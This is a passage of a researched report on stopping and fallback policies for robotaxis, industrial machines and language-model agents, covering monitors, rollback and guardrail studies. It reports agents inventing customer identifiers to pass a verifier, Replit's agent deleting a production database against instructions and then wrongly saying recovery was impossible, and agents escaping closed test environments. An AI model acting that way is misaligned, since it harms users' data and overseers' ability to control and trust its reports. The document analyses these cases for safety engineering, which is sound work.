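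The city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home, and police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, reported that city officials sharply criticised the stalled cars. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, in a statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. The officials and Waymo could both be right, since dark signals would have slowed the city without any driverless cars, and a car stopped in a junction adds to the delay. To estimate Waymo's share of the delay, investigators would need the place and duration of every stop and traffic data for the surrounding streets.

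Axios also points to lost contact with remote staff, because the power cut knocked out cellular networks. Hiring more staff would shorten the backlog of requests but would not help cars whose requests never reach the staff.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

Simple arithmetic can reproduce the backlog. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has ten remote assistants, who each need half a minute per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every two hours, so the assistants receive about eight a minute and hardly any car has to wait.

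During a power cut, each car needs help after every 30 minutes of driving. With all the cars moving, that would be 33 requests a minute, so a queue builds up. Waiting cars make no further requests, and the queue stops growing when 600 cars are driving and 400 are waiting, each for about 20 minutes. Requests have risen fourfold, but the average wait has gone from seconds to 20 minutes. With 20 assistants, the queue would almost disappear. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo's real ones may look quite different.)

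Stopping to request help from staff is a reasonable fallback for a single car because it takes little time and may prevent a crash. When more cars in a fleet do this at once, each stop causes more disruption because the cars need the same staff and road space. For example, a second car cannot stop in a parking bay that the first already occupies.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. Someone who answers requests in order of arrival might clear a car to proceed while another stalled car is still in front of it. Staff may need to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they and the software treat each car separately.

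Physical recovery has the same weakness. If each of 1,000 cars breaks down independently once in 1,000 hours and takes an hour to clear, the city has one stranded car on average. If all 1,000 stop together and crews can collect 60 an hour, clearing them all takes nearly 17 hours. Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of frozen taxis blocking emergency vehicles after an earthquake, flood or fire. Even a low failure rate for individual cars does not measure this risk, because a single cause can stop many cars at once.

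Smart Cities Dive reported that, as the power cut continued, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Waymo also announced a software update to give cars more information about regional power cuts. This might let a car cross a dark junction without asking a person, since a dark signal is much easier to interpret when every signal in the district is dark. But the update shifts some decisions from people back to the task policy, which could increase the risk of a wrong crossing. An operator could reduce demand sooner by refusing new trips and parking empty cars while there is still room for them.

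### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two legal texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect in a country only through that country's own process, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, those countries have six months to object. The regulation comes into force about the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

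The rules set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but some details are still disputed, including whether a car with no human fallback may meet a lower standard when it leaves its permitted conditions. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that it may not, and that every such car must aim to stop in a safe place where stopping is legal. The working group's experts recommended that the guidance omit one explanation of these fallbacks, because they had not fully explored how cars with and without a human fallback would differ.

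A car must also avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. Draft guidance says a car can behave acceptably even if other drivers may have to slow down, such as when it joins a road from a slip road or waits to turn. These examples concern one vehicle at a time, so the test is harder to apply to four hundred cars that each wait in a lane for a good reason.

The British paper on remote support suggests considering new requirements for what a car does when expected help doesn't come. Britain submitted it in October 2026, ten months after the San Francisco power cut.

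### Stops that leave no record

In the United States, NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. A company has no crash to report when a car detects a fault, reaches the shoulder and waits safely for a crew, so crash records omit most of the manoeuvres that worked.

Crash reports alone do not show how often automated vehicles stop themselves without crashing. If two fleets each report five crashes after a car stopped itself, but one fleet made 50 such stops and the other 50,000, their crash rates per stop are 10% and 0.01%. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, asked for crash reports to include whether the car had left its permitted conditions, had a relevant fault, started a minimal risk manoeuvre or used remote help. It also asked for the miles driven with the system on. Mileage would allow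 a crash rate per mile, but a success rate for the manoeuvre would also require a count of the manoeuvres that ended without a crash.

The UN rules require manufacturers to report not only crashes but also cases where a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that this requirement doesn't cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A taxi that stops as intended in the middle of a junction may therefore count as a success. It is also unclear whether a car that is only waiting for a confirmation check has reached such a condition, and the answer could change the count by hundreds on a day like 20 December.

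Near misses could provide more data than crashes. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested two warning measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of crashes from normal driving, distance scored 0.883 and time 0.832. Both may help to identify a risky approach to a stop, but neither would raise an alarm about a car standing in an empty junction, even if a fire engine needed to get through a minute later.

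## Stopping rules for industrial machines and robots

A press or a robot arm bolted to a factory floor usually stops where it is, whereas a driverless taxi has to look for a safe place. The factory machine's backup policy may be little more than a switch and a brake. Committees of manufacturers, regulators and safety specialists set most of the rules for stopping these machines in technical standards.

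Unlike a proof or a trial, a standard records what experienced engineers have agreed on, partly in response to accidents, and seldom includes the data behind its numbers. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, covers how far safeguards must be from the danger. It assumes certain speeds for a person who walks or reaches towards a machine, and describes them as "time tested and proven in practical experience", the same words used in the previous edition (ISO, 2010). An annex explains the formulas and values, but the phrase doesn't specify how many accidents or near misses the experience includes. Long use in many factories is a good reason to think that the speeds aren't badly wrong, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

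### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | Power to the motors | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Uncontrolled: the machine coasts, or mechanical brakes stop it |
| 1 | Stays on during the stop, then goes off | Controlled: the motors help to slow the machine |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | Controlled: the motors can then hold the machine still |

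A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, but it isn't always the quickest. Suppose a heavy roller takes 20 s to coast to a stop without power, but its motor could brake it in 2 s. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 32 m while the roller coasts and 3.2 m while the motor brakes it.

The faster stop works only if the motor and its electronics keep working for those two seconds. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, from the motor-drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE, matches category 1 to a function called SS1-t. In SS1-t, a timer cuts the power after a set time, whether or not the braking has succeeded.

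After a category 2 stop, work can resume quickly, but a control fault could also set the machine moving again.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button on a yellow background. ISO 13850, the standard for this function, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. *Stop Category*, from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, also rules out category 2 for stopping in danger.

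ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protection. Somebody has to notice the danger, reach a button and press it in time. If a person takes two seconds to react, a robot arm moving at 2 m/s covers 4 m before they do. The victim may also be unable to reach the button. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the first American robot death, in 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant and kept working. Nobody found him for 30 minutes.

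A protective stop halts the machine automatically when a sensor detects that someone has opened a gate, stepped on a pressure-sensitive mat or broken a light beam. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. It also requires safety mats to detect a 30 kg weight on a disc 80 mm across.

wenglor would restrict category 2 to changes of operating mode, but ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, also permits it for some protective stops. A safety function then has to check that the robot stays still, and cut the power if it moves. This reduces the cost of each stop, because a worker can load a part and step back, and the robot can continue without restarting its motors.

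### How the stopping function earns trust

ISO 13849 assigns performance levels to the parts of a control system that perform a safety function, such as a protective stop. Like aviation's assurance levels, these set how rigorously engineers must work, but they also limit how often the function may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
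| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | About 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | More than 10 million hours |

Designers choose the level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. A press that could crush a hand needs level e if a worker reaches in all day and would have no time to pull back. Even level d permits up to 40 dangerous failures of stopping functions a year in a fleet of 10,000 machines that each run for 4,000 hours a year. Such a failure injures someone only if the machine has to stop before anyone discovers the fault.

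Higher levels usually require redundancy and self-testing. In a common design, two switches in series supply the motor, so either can cut the power if the other sticks. The control system checks that both have opened before it allows a restart.

Without the check, the second switch adds much less protection. Suppose each switch fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, independently of the other. If nobody notices the first failure, the chance that both have failed after 40,000 hours is about 11%. If a test every eight hours takes the machine out of service after the first failure, the chance of both failing between two tests drops to about 0.003% over the same period. But if 2% of failures disable both switches together, the chance rises to about 0.8%. ISO 13849 therefore also requires precautions against common-cause failures, which also limited Littlewood and Rushby's calculation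 for two channels.

The stopping function must also be separate from the ordinary control program. A robot's path planner can request movement, but it must not be able to keep the power on after a light curtain has triggered a stop. As in Simplex, engineers can then change the planner without verifying the stopping function again, unless the change lengthens the stopping time, for example by allowing heavier loads or higher speeds.

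### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required a robot's safety functions to meet performance level d and have a redundant structure, unless a risk assessment justified something else. *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), an announcement by the American automation industry group A3, describes the new edition as the first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work.

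According to OEM Magazine, the new edition explicitly states functional safety requirements that the old one often implied. It introduces classes of robots with matching test methods, so the requirements can fit the danger each robot poses. It also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people. That specification limits the force and pressure of robots that may touch a person, so the robot doesn't always have to stop before contact.

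The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements. These matter for stopping because an intruder who can change a speed limit or switch off a protected zone can defeat a stopping function without damaging any of its parts. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that the part on robots grew from 50 to 95 pages and the part on complete installations from 72 to 223. The revision is too recent for the accident figures below to show whether it has made robots safer.

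### A light curtain 928 mm from the danger

A light curtain is a set of light beams across an opening. When a hand breaks a beam, the machine must stop before the hand reaches the danger. The traditional formula for the distance is

S = K × T + C.

S is the distance between the curtain and the danger, K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total stopping time. C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before it breaks a beam. For K = 1,600 mm/s, T = 0.5 s and C = 128 mm,

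S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm.

For fine curtains, the 2010 edition set the allowance C at 8 × (d − 14), where d is the diameter in millimetres of the smallest rod the curtain reliably detects. A 30 mm rod therefore gives an allowance of 128 mm. With a 14 mm rod, the allowance is zero and the curtain could be 800 mm from the danger.

The 2024 edition has a longer formula, which Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains:

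S = K × T + D_DS + Z.

D_DS replaces C and is the largest of the reaching allowances that apply. Z is a further allowance for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The approach speeds are 2,000 mm/s for hands and arms and 1,600 mm/s for walking. If the calculation at 2,000 mm/s gives more than 500 mm, the designer may use 1,600 mm/s instead, but the distance must be at least 500 mm. In the example, the faster speed gives 1,128 mm, so the designer may use the slower one. With a D_DS of 128 mm, the distance is still 928 mm if Z is zero, or 978 mm if Z is 50 mm.

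T includes the response time of the sensor and control system as well as the time the machine takes to stop. Engineers who measure T use the longest of ten stops. If worn brakes later raise T from 0.5 s to 0.6 s, the required distance becomes 1,088 mm, and a curtain placed for 0.5 s is 160 mm too close. Reducing T to 0.25 s would allow the curtain to be 528 mm away, which would save space and reduce the effort for someone who loads parts all day.

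The formula resembles the calculation for the vehicle and the wall, except that here the obstacle is a person walking towards the machine. It protects people only if they move no faster than the assumed speed. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 928 mm in 0.23 s, while the machine was still moving. ISO 13855 explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 or over.

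If the machine moves too, the distance must also include the machine's own travel. Suppose a mobile robot travelling at 1 m/s takes 0.1 s to respond and then brakes at 2 m/s². It stops after 0.6 s and 0.35 m, while a person walks 0.96 m towards it. The robot must therefore trigger the stop at least 1.31 m away, plus the other allowances. At 0.25 m/s, the same calculation gives about 0.4 m. A robot that slows down as people approach can keep working closer to them, but it gets less work done.

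### When cutting the power causes harm

A crane or vertical robot axis may need power to hold its load. IEC 60204-1 defines an uncontrolled stop only by the removal of power to the motors. The definition does not specify the state of mechanical or hydraulic brakes, according to a note reproduced in the online article *Stop Categories*. If the motor loses power 0.1 s before the brake grips, the load falls about 5 cm and reaches 1 m/s. With a 0.3 s delay, it falls 44 cm. A category 1 stop can avoid this by having the motor hold the load until the brake has closed. The motor cannot do this in a total power failure, so the brake also has to close by itself, usually with a spring.

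Stopping a robot can also leave a person trapped. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* recounts a 1984 death in which the back of a hydraulic robot trapped an experienced operator against a steel safety bar. If a robot's brakes lock when its power goes off, they may hold the arm in place and keep the person pinned. Rescuers then need a way to release the brakes or push the arm back by hand. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required that people be able to move a robot without drive power in an emergency.

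A machine could instead back away by itself. A since-replaced edition of ISO 13850 (ISO, 2006) acknowledged that an emergency stop may include reversing the movement, but set no rules for how to do it. Reversing helps a person in front of the arm but can crush someone behind it, so a fixed rule to reverse would be as risky as Cruise's rule to pull over after a side impact.

### Robots that fall when they stop

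For most robot arms, being stationary with the brakes on is a terminal safe set. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it may fall if its power goes off. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole from a lean of 5°, its head hits the floor about 1.2 s later at 7 m/s. It could land on someone standing 928 mm away. ISO 13855 doesn't cover this danger, because its scope excludes falls due to gravity.

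A category 2 stop would leave the motors on so that the robot could balance, but ISO 13850 doesn't allow that category for an emergency stop. A category 1 stop could let the robot crouch or lie down before the power goes off, but this takes time and depends on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. Even the recovery policy that Daneshmand and colleagues trained for a simulated four-legged robot sometimes failed to prevent a fall. Keeping people farther away than the robot can fall would protect them without relying on the controller, but it would rule out much of the work companies want such robots to do beside people.

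Existing standards leave a gap for mobile robots that balance actively. According to the proposal BSI published for a new standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that move on legs, on wheels or by other means and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

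In June 2026, ISO listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean completion around mid-2028. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) therefore described the standard as already developed prematurely. The draft covers only workplaces that restrict public access, and a second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

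### What accident records show about stops

Layne found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

Several cases involved a machine that started moving with someone in its way. One worker accidentally triggered a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck him. Another was on top of a robot looking for tools when an injection-moulding machine began its next automatic cycle. A third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. Where a machine was already waiting when the worker approached, the danger came from the task program restarting it, so a faster stop would not have helped.

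The standard precaution is to switch off the power and lock the switch before entering the guarded area. ISO 13855 also has rules for where reset and restart buttons go, so that nobody inside can reach one and start the machine. These rules act as a reverse condition.

Counts from other countries and databases are larger but have similar limits. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 severe accidents reported in the United States from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. The researchers call for more detailed accident reports and for sensors that detect individual hands and feet,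 because a sensor that looks only for a whole person can miss a hand.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 injury claims. The robot had power in 48.5% of them and no power in 18.8%, and its status was unclear from the descriptions in the other 32.7%. Stopping the robot could therefore have helped in at most 81% of claims, and probably far fewer, since a fifth of all claims came from overexertion and similar strains.

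Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have contributed. But they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. Claims could have fallen without any improvement in safety if fewer insured people worked near robots. But if robots became more common in Ohio, as they did worldwide, the risk per robot fell by more than 51%.

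Like the crash reports on automated cars, these records omit the stops that worked, so no one can use them to calculate how often the stopping function fails. The injury reports also often leave out whether the machine had a suitable sensor, whether someone had bypassed it, and whether the stop came too late or ended too soon. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the American workplace safety research institute NIOSH, notes that a standard classification for robot injuries would make such cases easier to find. To help engineers improve stops, the classification would also need to record what triggered the stop, how long the machine took to respond, and what started it again.

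## Trials and incidents with AI agents that act through software

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or calling a payment service, and ordinary software carries them out. The Simplex proof seems to suit such agents because it holds however bad the commands are. It does require that the agent cannot get around the monitor and that the monitor's model includes every effect of the agent's actions.

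### The assumptions of the proof in an office

Suppose an office agent has to pay a supplier's invoice of £1,200. It marks the invoice as paid in a spreadsheet, sends the money, and then emails a colleague to say so. At five o'clock, the colleague manually pays any invoice she hasn't received an email about. A monitor checks each of the agent's actions before it happens.

The monitor needs a model of what each action will do. This is easy for the spreadsheet, because software can compute exactly what the file will contain after the edit. The payment and the email are harder to predict, because the payment's result depends on the bank's fraud checks and on who owns the account, and the email's effect depends on how a person reads it. Describing an office also takes far more than the two numbers that were enough for the vehicle and the wall.

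Proving that a backup policy returns a system to safety also requires a known safe state. A vehicle can reach one by parking, but stopping a software agent can leave a situation that gets worse without it. For example, rented servers keep costing money, and a colleague can still make a scheduled invoice payment that should have been cancelled.

Delay is less of a problem for software than for vehicles. A payment can usually wait in a queue for an hour while somebody reviews it, but a monitor can't stop it once the money has left. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a service that rejects out-of-date actions at the moment of release and protects against sending the same action twice.

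A backup also needs enough authority to carry out the recovery, such as permission to restore files or cancel a transfer. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested a backup that could only give advice. A language model played a driver in a simulator, and the backup put into words a steering action chosen by a controller with full knowledge of the scene. The simulated driver reached the goal safely in 84.9% of runs when it had no special instructions, but in 53.3% when it followed advice only if convinced that the matter was urgent.

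Finally, the agent must not be able to corrupt the monitor. An agent with an administrator's password could edit the monitor's rules or switch it off, which would breach Sha's protection requirement. Sha describes an aircraft in which a guidance system certified to level C sends commands to an autopilot certified to level A, the highest level. In the office, a bank that enforces its own £2,000 daily limit could serve the same function as the autopilot, since the limit holds whatever the agent requests. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that were supposed to be closed, so developers can't assume this separation will hold.

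### What each fallback can reverse

When the monitor rejects an action, the system can refuse it, pause, or ask a person. These fallbacks prevent further steps but do not undo the ones the agent has already taken. The table shows what the other fallbacks can do about those earlier steps.

| Fallback | Spreadsheet edit | Payment | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Restores the old entry | Works only if the bank can still cancel the transfer | Works only if the email hasn't left the outbox |
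| Restore a snapshot | Restores the old file but loses later edits | Can erase the agent's record of the payment, but the money is still gone | Can erase the sender's copy, but the colleague keeps hers |
| Compensating action | Adds a correcting entry | Requests a refund, which the supplier may refuse | Sends a correction, which the colleague may read too late |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains this pattern by distinguishing the agent's context (the text and information it works from) from the state of the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some changes to the world.

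Restoring a snapshot can cause new harm. If an agent pays an invoice and the system then restores both the spreadsheet and the agent's context to their state before the payment, the agent sees the invoice listed as unpaid and pays it again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, several works from 2026, mostly preprints, show that such repetition can happen unless the system records which outside effects it has already released. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together but keeps information from previous attempts for the agent to use when it tries again.

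Compensating actions must be prepared before a failure. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes them when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. Planarian takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. Both systems depend on having compensating actions that work. If a recovery needs ten of them and each has an independent 98% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 82%.

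Stopping an agent partway through a task may be worse than letting it finish. If the monitor stops the agent before the payment, the colleague gets no email and pays the invoice by hand, so the supplier receives the right amount. If the monitor stops the agent just after the payment, the colleague still gets no email and pays the invoice again, so the supplier receives £2,400. Letting the agent send the email would have prevented the second payment.

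A suitable backup for this task would stop immediately if the money hasn't gone out, and otherwise send the email before stopping. But if the money went to the wrong account, an email saying that the supplier has been paid would be false, so the backup should report the mistake instead.

A designer could reduce the problem by delaying actions until the end of the task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating a task as a single unit that commits only if it meets all its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back its intermediate effects or compensates for them. The office system could keep the spreadsheet edit and the email as drafts until the payment passes its checks. But the payment and the email go through different services, so one could still succeed while the other fails.

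*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that undo outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still.

### Lost confirmations and interrupted changes

When a bank carries out an AI agent's payment but the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees only an error. If it tries again, it may pay twice. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle lost confirmations in 12 simulated office and computing tasks, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money. They ran each trial twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. This let them measure recovery only in trials where the agent completed the task in the normal run.

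Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In those trials, they recovered from a lost confirmation 46.7% of the time, averaged over three recovery methods. Simply retrying produced a duplicate effect, such as a second payment, in 53.3% of all trials.

Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. They completed 79.2% of normal runs but recovered only 21.5% of the time when they simply retried, so skill at a task is a poor predictor of how well an agent recovers.

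The most effective remedy was to make the services the agents used recognise idempotency keys. An idempotency key is an identifier that a program attaches to a request and keeps the same on every attempt, so that the service carries out the request only once. Only three of the 12 original services supported these keys. Extending support to all 12 raised the commercial models' recovery rate from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

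The researchers also varied the moment of failure in four tasks that involve several connected changes. The table gives the commercial models' recovery rates.

| Recovery method | Failure before the change | Failure halfway through | Change complete, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check what happened before trying again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

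All the successful recoveries from a half-finished operation came from one task, setting up a cloud service. The check showed that the new service already existed, so the agent could skip that step and finish. In a task that used the version-control program Git, the interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked further changes. The recovery method checked the state but had no permitted way to repair it, so the lock file remained.

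The results support the warning about halting halfway, although they come from only four tasks with simulated services. A monitor should stop an agent between changes if it can, because idempotency keys protect individual requests but don't repair a half-finished sequence.

### Undo and retry for cloud repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems without human help. They measure the severity of a fault with a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. Each repair attempt works as follows:

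1. The system records the current state.
2. The repair agent carries out a plan of up to 20 commands.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

The safety proof also uses induction. Each plan either leaves the system no worse or returns it to its earlier state, so the severity between plans never exceeds its starting level. The proof doesn't cover what happens during a plan. In one of the researchers' examples, the severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and customers might notice the increase.

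The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS therefore rejects any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. This rule keeps the agent in states it can recover from, much as a Simplex monitor does, but it would prevent the office agent from sending an ordinary payment or email. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that effects on external systems are hard to undo perfectly and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

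They tested the contribution of undo on 13 simulated faults, using the language model GPT-4o.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |

Retrying helped the agents little unless they could first undo the failed attempt. In this case, a recovery mechanism greatly improved task performance. The best competing agent repaired 6 of the 13 faults.

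STRATUS repaired nine faults in another set of 18, but this result is less convincing. In eight of the problems, the agents restarted failing components one by one, and the simulated fault did not return after a restart, whereas a real configuration error or hardware defect probably would.

The evidence also comes from test systems, not customers' live services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the wider field, reports that this is typical. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

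### Blocking an action or correcting the course

Many guardrails for language models only block an action and leave the agent to find another way. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In some setups, a verifier checked each proposed action and sent it back for revision if it broke a rule, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order.

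The verifier caught up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, though another passage in the study gives this figure as a share of conversations. After at least one block, agents completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in complex shop tasks. In most setups, fewer than 5% of conversations ended with the task complete and no rule broken. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. Even a monitor that runs as a separate program can fail this way if it relies on information the agent supplies.

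The verifier and the agent used the same language model, so they may have shared errors. After three failed attempts, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, whereas Simplex would have substituted an action from the backup. The experiment is therefore evidence about retries by an agent, not takeovers by a separate backup. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has independently replicated the finding and rates its certainty as very low.

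Pandya and colleagues instead trained a guardrail, ReGuard, to take over and correct the agent's course. It is a small language model with about a billion parameters. It learns through reinforcement learning to estimate the same kind of value that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, but from a text description and without a worst-case opponent. It learns from outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, rather than from text that people have labelled unsafe.

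In a driving simulation, the researchers first let each controller steer a vehicle past obstacles for the whole trip.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

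ReGuard then served as a backup for three other language models, without being retrained for each one. It led to more safe arrivals than the alternatives. A guardrail that only blocked actions had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it expected a collision. This guardrail did not help the vehicle reach its goal more often, and ending a simulation would not prevent a real collision.

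Adding a recovery policy to the blocking guardrail made little difference. The guardrail's monitor had learned to test the safe set instead of the recoverable set, so it recognised actions that would cause a collision in the next step, when recovery was often already impossible.

ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which its backup would have failed to recover. The theorem in *Human-AI Safety* requires accurate predictions of whether the backup will succeed, so its guarantee does not apply to ReGuard.

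The shopping test was closer to office work. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded with seven of eight carts. The small model the researchers built ReGuard from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence that the training helped.

ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, and it learns one fixed safety requirement. Software can compute the total of a shopping cart, but a simulator for the office agent would have to predict when the colleague reads her email and what she does next.

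### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held live data. Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

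When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He then found that the rollback did work, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack reports that Replit's documentation had already described a rollback function that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses database changes too.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an interview quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. These accounts may describe the same event, if Lemkin started a rollback that relied on copies Replit had stored. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the claim that no rollback was possible, but quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as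 saying the company had backups.

Several of the proof's assumptions had failed before anyone needed the backup. The order not to change anything was only text in the agent's instructions and did not lock the database, and the agent had enough access to delete live data. A monitor outside the agent's control could have rejected the command without access to the agent's reasons for proposing it.

The backup survived, which suggests that the agent could not reach all the stored copies. But Lemkin's first information about the backup came from the agent that had just failed. He suspected that it had either invented its answer or not known what recovery options existed. A user in this position should check the platform's own list of checkpoints, because users won't try a working fallback if they believe it doesn't exist.

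Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases limits what a bad command can affect, even if the agent continues to misread instructions. A drawback of rollback is that it discards every change made after the checkpoint. It also could not have recalled any emails the agent had sent to people in the database, if it had sent them.

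### Extending proofs to general AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for mathematically guaranteeing the safety of AI systems that do many kinds of work. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. In the wall example, the equations of motion are the world model, "do not hit the wall" is the specification, and the argument about braking distance is the proof.

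Supporters argue that AI can now do much of the work that made such proofs impractical. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, points out that checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. An untrusted AI system could therefore search for a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate, and a small, trusted program could check the result.

The world model also doesn't have to predict everything exactly. Ammann wants models that can represent uncertainty even where nobody knows the probabilities. A specification could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. While the system runs, a monitor would check whether observations still fit the model, as Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did when the fan came on.

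Critics doubt that anyone can build a usable world model for a general agent. It would have to cover people, companies and other AI systems that react to what the agent does, and a harmful effect that the model left out could invalidate the guarantee. If the model allowed for every possible reaction to an email, the agent might never be permitted to send one. The quadrotor researchers faced the same trade-off when they chose a range of disturbances, but they could measure the forces on their aircraft thousands of times under similar conditions.

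Writing the specification is another obstacle. "Spend no more than £2,000 a day" is easy to state formally, but "do not mislead the supplier" isn't. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies correct specifications as a bottleneck that better enforcement alone can't remove. Ammann agrees that, as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and check them.

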